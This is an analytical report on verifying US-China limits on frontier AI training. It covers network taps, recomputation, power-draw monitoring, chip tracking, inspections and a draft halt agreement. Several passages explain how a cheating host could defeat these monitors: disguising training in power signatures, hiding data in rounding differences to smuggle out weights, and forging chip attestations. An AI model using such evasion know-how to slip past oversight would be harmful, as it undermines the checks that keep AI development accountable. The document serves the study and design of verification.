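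Shih and colleagues want research and development on these mechanisms that both countries can trust. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing, and work with public authorities and industry. They present this as preparation for more capable systems that may require more ambitious measures. The proposal is stronger than a hotline because it aims to have verification methods ready when governments want them.

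The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, had already made similar requests. Their Venice statement of September 2024 asked governments and philanthropists to fund research on verification that protects privacy. It suggested that such methods might eventually let states check one another's declarations of significant training runs, which is close to the example rule. Their Shanghai statement of July 2025 called for red lines that states could verify. The signatories, who include the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, have influence but cannot commit their governments. IAPS also counts a few Chinese companies among the signatories of an earlier statement from Beijing.

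### Three precedents

Scientists have sometimes prepared verification methods before governments were ready to use them. The clearest case is the Group of Scientific Experts, which the disarmament conference in Geneva set up in 1976 to study how countries could jointly detect nuclear tests. Although a comprehensive test ban seemed remote for most of the group's existence, its members designed a network of seismic stations and held worldwide trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995.

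In the first trial, countries mainly shared summary measurements, such as when a tremor arrived and how strong it was. In the second, they also exchanged the full recordings. When serious treaty negotiations began in 1994, governments already had a tested design to discuss. The treaty's monitoring network grew out of the 1995 trial.

This is good evidence that technical work can continue without a political agreement and make a later one easier. But the work took about two decades, and the end of the Cold War probably did more than seismology to make the treaty possible. Unlike AI researchers, the group could also practice without revealing anything about weapons, because earthquakes happen everywhere and seismologists already shared data about them. The closest substitute for AI would be open models and university training runs, which are much smaller than the runs an agreement would limit.

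The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 concerned a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban underground nuclear tests larger than 150 kilotons. The treaty had not entered into force. American officials suspected Soviet violations, but many seismologists thought the officials were overestimating the size of Soviet tests. Seismic waves lose less strength in the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than in the rock under Nevada, so the same explosion looks larger in Kazakhstan.

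Each government let the other's scientists measure one of its explosions, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. The Americans preferred to lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The Soviets preferred seismic measurements from a distance, which intruded less on the host. The experiment used both methods. In 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol that allowed both in specified cases, and the treaty took effect that December, 16 years after they signed it.

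An AI version would be fairly easy to design. Each government would train a model of no commercial value at one of its data centers, and the other would estimate the total compute used, by an agreed method. The host would then reveal the true figure. The two sides might try several kinds of monitoring equipment, as the 1988 scientists did.

The result would show how much error the example rule has to tolerate. Suppose the estimates could be wrong by 30 percent in either direction. A legal run just under 10^26 FLOP might then be estimated at almost 1.3 × 10^26, so inspectors could treat only estimates above that as proof that an undeclared run had crossed the threshold. A developer whose run was underestimated by 30 percent could reach almost 1.9 × 10^26 without exceeding that level. Negotiators could then decide whether they could accept this error or needed a better method.

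The 1988 experiment broke a technical deadlock between governments that had already chosen a limit. A good measurement would not by itself bring the United States and China to an agreement, because they have not yet chosen a limit.

The third precedent is the only one in which American and Chinese laboratories worked together directly, and it ended badly. In the mid-1990s, scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, began exchanges with their Chinese counterparts. They discussed how to verify a test ban and protect nuclear material from theft, and in 1998, near Beijing, they demonstrated methods of guarding and accounting for such material.

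In May 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, published a report alleging that China had stolen American warhead designs. The exchanges stopped, although the best-known alleged theft, of information on the W88 warhead, dated from before they began, and the subjects under discussion were fairly harmless. They stopped because the people who understood verification also worked on weapons, and members of Congress saw any contact between the two sides as an opportunity for spying.

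AI researchers face the same difficulty, since the people best able to test frontier models often work for the companies that build them. Governments could send testing institute staff who have never worked on an unreleased model. That would reduce suspicion, but fewer of these testers would know how a developer might hide something.

### Would the notices be honest?

An incident channel depends on the sender's willingness to admit mistakes. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) states that self-reporting by developers does not replace external verification, and neither does self-reporting by governments. A company may hide an incident from its own government to avoid lawsuits, and a government that does learn of one may hide it from the other government to avoid embarrassment. A government could also launch a cyberattack deliberately and send a notice calling it an accident.

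Supporters can reply that the victim will often detect the intrusion anyway, so the country responsible has some reason to report it. Suppose that American AI agents cause 20 reportable incidents in China in a year and that Chinese authorities independently discover five of them. If American officials do not know which five, an attempt to conceal one incident would succeed three times in four, but an attempt to conceal any five would succeed only about one time in five.

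This works only while the sender doesn't know which incidents the other side has found. If American officials know which five China has found, they can report exactly those and appear completely honest. China would then learn very little about accidents inside American laboratories from a good record of notices, because those accidents have no Chinese victims to discover them. The same limit applies to the example rule, because an undeclared training run has no victim either.

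The recipient of a notice may also use it against the sender. In September 2026, three American government agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the capabilities of American models, a charge Beijing called groundless. A Chinese official would hesitate to send technical details of an accident to a government that might use them in the next accusation. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China, according to The Korea Times. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how both sides protect sensitive information. A written promise not to use notices for sanctions or prosecutions might help, though each government would have to trust the other to keep it.

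Another objection is that talks may take the place of limits. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is." A dialogue lets a president who opposes regulation show that he is doing something about the danger. Officials could meet twice a year for a decade to exchange views on best practices without any company having to change what it does.

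Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. If he is right, the talks are not taking the place of a stronger agreement, because neither government would sign one now. That reasoning seems to hold for the present, but after a serious accident both leaders might suddenly want limits and find that nobody had tested a way to check them.

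The pace of the technical work therefore matters more than the number of meetings. If joint research takes as long as the Group of Scientific Experts did, it will probably come too late to affect the systems that worry people now. The 1988 experiment was much quicker. American and Soviet leaders approved it in December 1987, and their scientists had measured both explosions within ten months. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI companies urged the US government to help with this work by supporting tools for pacing frontier development, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

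## The case for equipment that reports compliance and little else

Some researchers would direct that technical work toward equipment that checks compliance with a rule and gives the inspector almost no other information. Under the example rule, an inspector needs to know whether an undeclared training run passed 10^26 FLOP, but does not need the model's weights, training data or code. If equipment in the data center can report this, and the host can confirm that no other information leaves the building, the host has less reason to refuse the equipment.

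Harack and colleagues are among the more hopeful supporters of this approach. They note that cryptography already supports verification across the Internet, and think states could verify computing on a comparable scale without exposing secrets. They think so even on deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that companies will learn to train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that treaties may have to cover even the secret computing of militaries and intelligence agencies.

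The Internet comparison has a weakness. Two people who exchange encrypted messages both want the encryption to work, but a cheating host wants the check to fail, and it owns the building, the chips and the power supply.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues break the inspector's two jobs, checking declared work and ruling out undeclared work, into verifying four claims. The claims are that the host's models and outputs came from the work it described, that they have the properties the rule requires, that known data centers have no unexplained computing time, and that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. A cheat would target whichever claim is easiest to fake, so the weakest check limits how well the whole system works.

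They then describe six sets of methods, which they call layers. A complete version of any layer would cover all four claims by itself, and governments could use several in case one failed.

| Layer | What it can show | What it assumes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | What a chip ran, in the most detail | Nobody hid a flaw in the chip's design or manufacture | Some versions are common, but not secure enough against a government |
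| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | Both sides can vet the taps, and no data goes around them | Designs and early pilots |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Whether the declared work adds up to the computing that took place | Trusted machines can repeat some of the work, and nobody tampers with the sensors | Laboratory tests |
| Whistleblower programs | Any violation that an employee knows about | Some of those who know are willing to report it | Could start soon |
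| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Those involved cannot all lie convincingly | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Any violation that spies, hackers or intercepted signals reveal | The agency can get access | Already in use |

The three layers that rely on people need little new technology, but they are probably the hardest for Beijing to accept, because it objects to inspections based on spies or informants and has broad secrecy laws. The equipment layers are more politically acceptable, but Baker and colleagues warn that a determined host could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

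Using several layers helps only if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each independently missed 30 percent of violations, all three would miss the same violation less than 3 percent of the time. But network taps and power meters both depend on inspectors knowing about every cable that enters the building, so one mistake could undermine both. The paper draws on 18 expert interviews, but it is a working paper that had not gone through peer review.

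### Processing secrets that the inspector cannot see

Checking a training run requires processing the host's secrets, and confidential computing allows this without showing them to the inspector. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that run only software both parties have approved and keep the data hidden from both. The processor can produce an attestation, a signed report of what it ran.

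Nvidia already offers a version of this in its AI chips. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced government, which might extract the secret key a chip uses to sign its reports and use it to forge them. Both governments would also have to trust the same chip, and the H20 dispute suggests that Beijing would not trust an American one.

The confidential processing could instead happen in a separate building. Harack and colleagues propose one scheme in which simple, narrow-purpose verification devices in the host's data centers would gather evidence. A mutually verified data center, whose hardware and software both sides had examined, would analyze that evidence without revealing it to either side. The two governments would then have to agree on a small number of trusted machines rather than on millions of AI chips. They would still have to build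 that data center and satisfy themselves that neither had tampered with it.

### One check from start to finish

Suppose a company has a data center with 100,000 chips, and its government declares that the company uses them only to answer customers' questions. An inspector wants to know whether the company is also training a large model on some of them.

The company declares which models it is running, with what software and settings. A network tap then records the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for such a device on the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. The device computes a hash of the traffic, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data. The inspector receives the hashes but cannot reconstruct the traffic from them.

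Each side must also be sure that the other has not tampered with the tap. The design uses passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fiber so that two parties can receive the same signal. The host can confirm that only hashes reach the inspector, and the inspector can confirm that the host did not change them. Neither side has to trust a processor the other supplied, so the design avoids much of the problem behind Beijing's complaint about the H20.

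The host keeps the full records but cannot rewrite them undetected, because the new version would not match the hash that the inspector already holds. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storage would be a negligible part of a modern data center's cost.

The inspector chooses records at random only after this. To stop either side from steering the choice, each could seal a number in advance, and both would then reveal their numbers and combine them to produce the random number. Cankaya and colleagues use this procedure elsewhere in their device, and it would work equally well for choosing records.

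The host sends the chosen records to the trusted data center, where machines repeat the work. If a record is a customer's question, the machines run the declared model on it and compare the answers. If it is part of a declared training run, they could start from a saved copy of the weights, repeat the next few steps on the same data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. The inspector learns whether the results match but does not see the weights or the question.

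A mismatch would start an investigation rather than prove a violation, since the host may have logged the wrong software version or had a faulty chip. The host could correct the record and submit more samples from the same period. If the mismatches continued, the inspector could ask for managed access to the site.

Repeating the computation behind answers to customers helps an inspector look for secret training by accounting for the chips' time. Once the inspector knows that the declared work was genuine and roughly how long it should have taken, the remaining time is all that a secret training run could have used. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The time estimate is a weak point, because a host could do the work efficiently and claim that it took longer.

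The tap's location also matters, because a tap on the outside cables is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving but does not directly stop the work. A government could train a forbidden model and use it inside the same building. The example rule concerns the training itself, so inspectors would probably want taps between the chips as well. Cankaya and colleagues are studying these separately.

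### How many samples are enough

If a share f of the records is false and the inspector checks n records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of the host's records are false and the inspector checks n of them at random, the chance that every record checked is accurate is (1 − f)^n. If 1 percent of the records are false and the inspector checks 300, that chance is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so the inspector has about a 95 percent chance of catching the host.

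The total number of records hardly affects the result, so a very large data center does not need a larger sample. If each record stands for the same amount of computing, the inspector can also use the formula to work out the smallest secret project they could catch.

| Share of work misdeclared in a 100,000-chip data center | Equivalent number of chips | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Samples for a 95 percent chance of detection |
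|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 100 | about 79 years | about 3,000 |
| 1 percent | 1,000 | nearly 8 years | about 300 |
| 10 percent | 10,000 | about 290 days | about 30 |

A host that wanted to finish quickly would have to misdeclare a large share of the work, which the inspector could detect with a few dozen samples. Spreading the project across the country would make it harder to find. If the country had two million chips and the project used 10,000 of them, or 0.5 percent, an inspector sampling from the whole country would need about 600 records to find it.

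These figures assume that a recomputation always exposes a false record. If it does so only 80 percent of the time, 300 samples give a 91 percent chance of detection instead of 95 percent. Honest records can also fail to match. If one in 1,000 does, an inspector who checks 300 has a 26 percent chance of finding at least one mismatch at a data center that has done nothing wrong.

The trusted machines would have a manageable amount of work. Suppose each sample is ten seconds of training on 100,000 chips. A trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips would take at least 1,000 seconds to repeat it, so 300 samples would take about three and a half days. It could take longer in practice, since a model spread over many thousands of chips may be awkward to run on fewer.

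The formula depends on three conditions that have little to do with mathematics:

- The choice must be random. A host that can guess which records the inspector will pick can keep those honest and lie about the rest.
- The records must be complete before the inspector chooses. If the host can lose a record without penalty, it will lose the false ones, so the agreement would have to treat a missing record as a mismatch.
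- No relevant machines may operate outside the tap. A data center could pass every check while the same government trained a model at a site that it never declared.

### Small differences between honest runs

Two computers may run the same model correctly on the same input and still give different outputs. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model received the same input 1,000 times and gave 80 different outputs, even though it was set to always choose the most likely next word. An inspector who required an exact match would therefore often accuse honest hosts.

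The DiFR method measures the size of each difference. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the model gives every possible token a score, and the software usually adds random numbers so that the model does not always make the same choice. Under DiFR, the host and the inspector generate those random numbers from the same starting number, or seed, so most of the remaining differences come from rounding.

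The inspector's machine reads the host's text and calculates its own scores at each position. The measure for one token is:

gap = score of the inspector's preferred token − score of the token the host reported

If both machines produced the same token, the gap is zero. If the inspector's machine scores "river" at 4.31 and "stream" at 4.30, and the host reported "stream," the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. A gap of 2 would be suspicious. The inspector averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set by testing honest machines.

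In the tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, DiFR could detect almost perfectly when a host had replaced the declared model with a heavily compressed version. A variant that also compares short summaries of the model's internal calculations needed only two tokens, but it requires the host to save extra data. Checking the text is faster than generating it, because the inspector's machine can process the whole answer at once.

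The choice of trusted machines affects how much cheating the method can detect. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest results from different types of Nvidia chips and different ways of dividing the work, the results for their largest model varied more, and the standard version of the test could no longer reliably detect some small changes. The test worked well again when the host and the inspector used the same equipment. A trusted data center would therefore detect cheating better with the same kinds of chips as the sites it checks, including Chinese chips if the host uses them.

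The tests covered only inference, on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). Recomputing training is probably harder because each step starts from the result of the previous one, so small differences can build up. Recomputing only short samples of training would limit the buildup, but the inspector would need many saved copies of the weights.

Exact repetition may become more common. Researchers have shown that inference can give identical results if the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay fixed. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that does this for one of its leading models, supposedly with little loss of speed. Exact repetition would also close a gap in their own design, because a host can hide data in any small differences that inspectors must tolerate in a model's answers.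 They estimate that, in the worst case, a host could send a whole model out of a very large data center this way in under three days.

In theory, a host could avoid recomputation by supplying a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was correct and reveals nothing else about it. At present, producing such a proof takes far too much computation. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a fairly small model.

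### What the power supply reveals

Power meters are attractive because the inspector can own them and attach them outside the chips, where the host's software cannot alter the readings. Four studies published between September and November 2026 tested how much such measurements reveal.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded the current in five-second samples while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software told training, inference and other computing apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They then disguised training in four ways and tested a detector on each disguise after preparing it for the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, but the hardest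 only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. An additional test raised the rate for the hardest disguise to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

An inspector cannot prepare examples of every way a host might disguise forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the work the host was allowed to do and flagged anything that looked different. On one H200 running a small model, the monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

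That is an excellent result for one chip, but it might not be practical for a whole data center. If every chip in a 100,000-chip data center raised false alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. They would have to monitor a sample of chips or look for many simultaneous alarms. Kimpson also found that if the host secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording permitted work, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. Inspectors would therefore need close control of the recording session.

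A meter on the whole building would be easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect large training runs by the rhythm of their power use. The chips calculate together, then pause to exchange results, so power use rises and falls about once a second. Because the rhythm drifts, the researchers followed it with a tracking method used in sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. In simulations, they detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings.

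The best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of those recordings, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 percent of disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93 to 267 percent. If the same held at large scale, a secret run that would normally take 29 days on 100,000 chips would take 56 to 106 days, giving inspectors more time. But the researchers had no measurements from a real data center, and other work with a regular rhythm could trigger the same alarm.

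Detecting training is easier than measuring it. The example rule depends on the number of operations, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that a meter limits that number only weakly. The energy cost of an operation varies with the number format and the data, so the same electricity can pay for very different amounts of work. Their calculation comes down to this:

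most hidden work = (declared work × uncertainty in energy per operation + uncertainty in other power use) ÷ energy per hidden operation

On an Nvidia A100, one operation in a common 16-bit format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and the inspector could not tell which figure applied. With the chip 42 percent busy on declared work, that range leaves about 143 watts unexplained, and uncertainty about idle power adds another 41. The most efficient hidden operations used about 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 watts could power some 360 trillion of them a second. That is 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared format, which is possible because the hidden work could use a faster, less precise format.

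This is a worst case, and real programs may never reach it. The researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 41% of the chip's capacity, which is still far too much. When they assumed that the inspector could also recompute the declared work, and added other restrictions, the limit on hidden capacity fell to 5.9%. In a 100,000-chip data center, that would be about 6,000 chips, enough to pass 10^26 FLOP in under a year and a half. For the example rule, power meters therefore seem useful mainly for showing where inspectors should recompute more of the work.

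### Which equipment suits existing chips

Another method restricts communication between chips. Thousands of chips must exchange a great deal of data to train a large model, but a group of chips answering customers needs to exchange much less with the outside. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. At the rate used for the example rule, one such group would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors would check the networking equipment without needing to read any code.

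Slow links would prevent a data center from doing large training runs, so they would suit sites that the host declares for inference only. If a company later wanted to train there, its government would declare the run and the inspector would approve faster links. The method would become less reliable if developers learned to train with much less communication, as Scher and Thiergart expect they may.

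| Equipment | What the inspector learns | Existing chips of either country? |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation by the chip | Which software and model it ran, in as much detail as the agreement allows | Only chips with strong enough security, so some would need replacing |
| Network taps with recomputation | Hashes, and whether the sampled work matches | Probably, but the trusted machines must match or imitate the host's chips |
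| Secure processor beside each chip | Whether the chip's memory fits the declared work | Possibly, after redesign of the hardware around the chip |
| Limits on links between chips | That a group of chips cannot exchange enough data for large training | Probably, with changes to networking equipment |
| Power measurement | Whether the pattern of use looks like training | Probably, but each type of chip needs its own tests |

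The entries for Chinese chips are inferences from how the equipment works. All the physical power measurements described here, and the DiFR tests, used Nvidia chips. A Huawei chip also draws power and sends data over cables, so the same methods could plausibly work on it, but someone would have to record its power use, learn how its rounding differs and repeat the experiments. This would be a good subject for joint research because Chinese laboratories could do it without showing Americans a frontier model.

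Attestation would be the most precise method, but it seems the least suitable place to start because it depends on trust in the chip's designer, which the two governments lack. Taps and limits on links are less precise, but each side could examine them separately and replace a suspicious part without replacing the chip.

### Pilots and readiness

Two companies are building pilot systems. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is combining network taps and DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, is fitting monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team controls Lucid's test plan, tries to defeat the equipment, and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo is the source for this information and gave no results for either pilot. Both companies develop the technology, so they have an interest in showing that it works, though Lucid's arrangement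 gives outsiders more control than most companies would allow.

Amodo also hosted the H200 that Kimpson and Gargiulo and Kulp used. Their findings include clear failures, which makes them more credible than a developer's own demonstration. But the field is small, and Mauricio Baker and Gabriel Kulp helped write both the six-layer paper and some of the power studies. An independent team, preferably with Chinese members, should repeat the main experiments before either government relies on them.

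Estimates of readiness differ partly because they cover different things. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration tap in a few months, but had not built one. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of a secure processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. They also judged that the great majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, roughly in line with the five years Harack and colleagues allowed for data-center rules.

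Research from 2026 supports the more cautious estimates. Researchers have begun testing power measurement, but only on single chips and in simulations. A demonstration on one rack would be a real advance, although a government that wanted to cheat would have far more money and patience than most test teams. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors who can enter a data center could count the chips and install security cameras now.

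## The case for inspectors and control of chips

Physical access can replace some missing verification technology, so some researchers think governments could verify even strict limits on AI now if they were worried enough to open their laboratories to inspectors and control the supply of chips.

Scher and Thiergart made this argument in 2024. They assumed that an agreement would have strong political support and that any cheater would be a government with ample resources. They then matched verification methods to each of three goals that an agreement might set.

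| Goal | What inspectors with access could do now | What still needs better technology |
|---|---|---|
| Know where the AI chips are | Count chips in data centers and install cameras to show that none leave | Chips that securely report their own location |
| Know that those chips are not doing a large training run | Rule out sites with too few chips, and slow the links between groups of chips | Repeating samples of the work on machines that both sides trust |
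| Know that a test of a model was genuine | Little beyond watching the test | Secure chips that identify the model, and tests that measure danger reliably |

Servers in several countries could estimate a chip's location by timing its answers to their signals. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers from the server. The owner can delay an answer but cannot speed it up. However, someone who extracts the key that the chip uses to sign its answers can have another machine answer in its place. An inspector who counts the chips in person avoids this problem.

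Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for secret data centers, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run across many sites. At the rate used for the example rule, six sites with 5,000 chips each could together reach 10^26 FLOP in about 96 days.

The claim that access can replace technology holds up well for locating chips. It is weaker for training, because a camera can show that a chip has stayed in its rack but not what it is calculating. It fails for tests, because an inspector can watch an entire test without knowing whether it measures the right thing.

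### Inspectors inside the companies

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, go further and propose "whole-lab inspection." American and Chinese inspectors would work inside leading AI companies in each other's countries, question employees, and have read-only access to internal messages, code, work logs and data on chip use.

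Companies already keep most of the records inspectors would need. According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data and automate work, and they save logs of experiments. Inspectors could search this material with AI tools, then ask what each computing job is for, starting with those that use the most compute.

This would allow rules that could not be checked by measuring power use, such as a limit on how long AI agents may do AI research without supervision, or a ban on training models in certain skills. The example rule would require far less inspection, since an inspector would only have to find the large jobs and add up their compute.

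Secrecy law is an obstacle to inspections in both countries. Choussat and Khoja argue that governments can already steal AI companies' secrets easily, because employees change jobs, post breakthroughs on internal message boards and can be bribed, and hackers have many ways in. They conclude that inspectors would learn little that a rival could not get anyway.

That argument is fair for general ideas about how to train models, which spread quickly, but less convincing for code and weights, which some companies now protect much better. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic trains sensitive models on isolated clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. A Chinese inspector who could read the company's code would undo some of that work. Congress would also find it harder to approve access for Chinese officials than to tolerate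 thefts it could not prevent.

The same article describes Dario Amodei's November 30, 2026, proposal for a federal law that would place independent assessors inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Giving Chinese inspectors that access would be a much larger concession.

Inspectors in known companies would not see a secret project elsewhere. To detect one, Choussat and Khoja would compare the compute that companies declare with production and sales records that the main chip producers would have to hand over, and would check satellite images and electricity use. They think that if either government refused or withdrew access, the other could slow that government's AI development through export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. This fallback conflicts with the inspections, because a government that expects cyberattacks on its training runs has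 good reason to keep foreign inspectors away from its code.

### A draft agreement for a halt

Researchers at MIRI have written the most detailed proposal for a halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop progress toward AI that is smarter than people at every cognitive task until someone can build it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and other countries would join later. The suggested thresholds are far below the example rule's 10^26 FLOP:

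| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |

Nobody would be allowed to keep a group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the rate used for the example rule, they would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and almost five years to reach 10^24, so an owner who obeyed the limit could not do much harm by training alone.

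The participating countries would find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, power use, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Owners would gather the chips at monitored sites, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. The inspectors would start by checking whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Over time, tamper-resistant equipment on the chips could do some of this work, so fewer intrusive visits would be needed.

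The low thresholds make the agreement much harder to verify than the example rule. A violator would need only about 290 hidden chips to reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, compared with about 29,000 to reach 10^26. Donald Mahley's 2001 objection to the biological weapons protocol, that inspectors cannot cover a very large number of possible sites, therefore applies again.

The thresholds also rule out the exceptions that both governments usually demand. An exempt military site with 300 chips could break the main prohibition in MIRI's agreement in about three months, though it would hardly matter under the example rule. Inspectors would therefore need access to the sites that the two governments are least likely to open.

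Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that advances in AI would make it less effective. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist and offer a staged version that starts with smaller steps.

They also accept that two countries are not enough. They estimated that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, close to ChinaTalk's later figure of six to seven. If both countries paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. They expect other governments to join once those governments understand the danger, and would use sanctions and visa bans against any that refuse. Members could go further to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a determined project.

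The conditions for ending the halt might include a several-year record of solving problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Experts would also have to agree that the alignment methods work on superintelligence. No inspector could measure whether these conditions had been met, so a government that wanted to resume training could claim that they already had been.

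### Research, whistleblowers and interviews

Better algorithms could make up for a cap on compute, so the MIRI agreement would also ban research that advances frontier AI or undermines verification. It would still allow narrow uses of AI, such as self-driving cars.

This research is hard to observe. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a finding that developers used fewer than eight H100s, or the equivalent, to develop about half the innovations in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. The MIRI agreement would let anyone keep twice as many chips without monitoring, so much of the banned research could be done on legal chips.

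Scher replies that many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want a bigger cluster. If the large clusters are all monitored, inspectors can review the code of each training run for methods that nobody has published or approved. Such a method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. The review would not help if the team had a large hidden cluster.

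Scher lists 28 ways to check or support research limits, some of which resemble existing practice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and an AI agreement could similarly place full-time auditors in companies. Several employees from different divisions could also sign regular statements that their company is doing no forbidden research, though Scher admits these would be useless against a highly competent cheat. Polygraphs are another weak option because scientists have not established that they work for screening, but he thinks a suspicious result could still prompt a closer look.

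He considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the best ways to find secret projects. Whistleblowers would need an anonymous channel, protection from retaliation and a reason to take the risk. His model is a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

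Insiders are more likely to expose a secret project when many people know about it. For a rough estimate, suppose each person who knows has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it within the year is then about 92 percent if 500 people know and about 10 percent if only 20 do. A government would screen its staff and threaten those who talked, which would lower both figures.

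Scher expects AI systems to take over much or perhaps all of the research by the time an agreement takes effect. Governments could then run secret projects with very few people, so whistleblowers would become less useful. One advantage he sees is that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

Beijing has opposed inspections based on informants since the nuclear test-ban talks, and an offer of money and asylum to Chinese engineers would look like recruitment by a foreign intelligence service. Washington would probably see a Chinese offer to engineers in California the same way. A confidential channel to a joint body might be easier to accept than one run by either government, but an engineer in a secret military project would still commit a serious crime by using it.

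Interviews are more likely to be accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question a plant's staff, and China has let American audit inspectors question Chinese accountants with Chinese officials taking part. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct by the interviewers. But an employee is unlikely to reveal a secret project in front of the government that runs it, so supervised interviews would mainly help inspectors find contradictions between people's accounts and written records.

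Scher warns that governments could use research controls for repression. A list of AI researchers whose devices the state monitors and whose papers it reviews would help any government that wanted to silence them. In the United States, courts might strike down a general requirement to submit AI papers for approval, although existing law restricts publication of nuclear weapon designs and some patent applications.

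Scher is uncertain whether governments could verify research limits. His uncertainty deserves some weight because he works at MIRI, which favors a halt, and helped write both the draft agreement and the 2024 report.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on another approach, a "hardwired" pause. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it to the magazine Nautilus. Under the plan, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Frontier training would stop for about ten years, but people could keep using existing models.

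To train a model, a chip must work backward from the error to find how each weight should change, then store the new weights. An inference-only chip restricts these operations, and its designers could also make it run only models that have passed a safety review.

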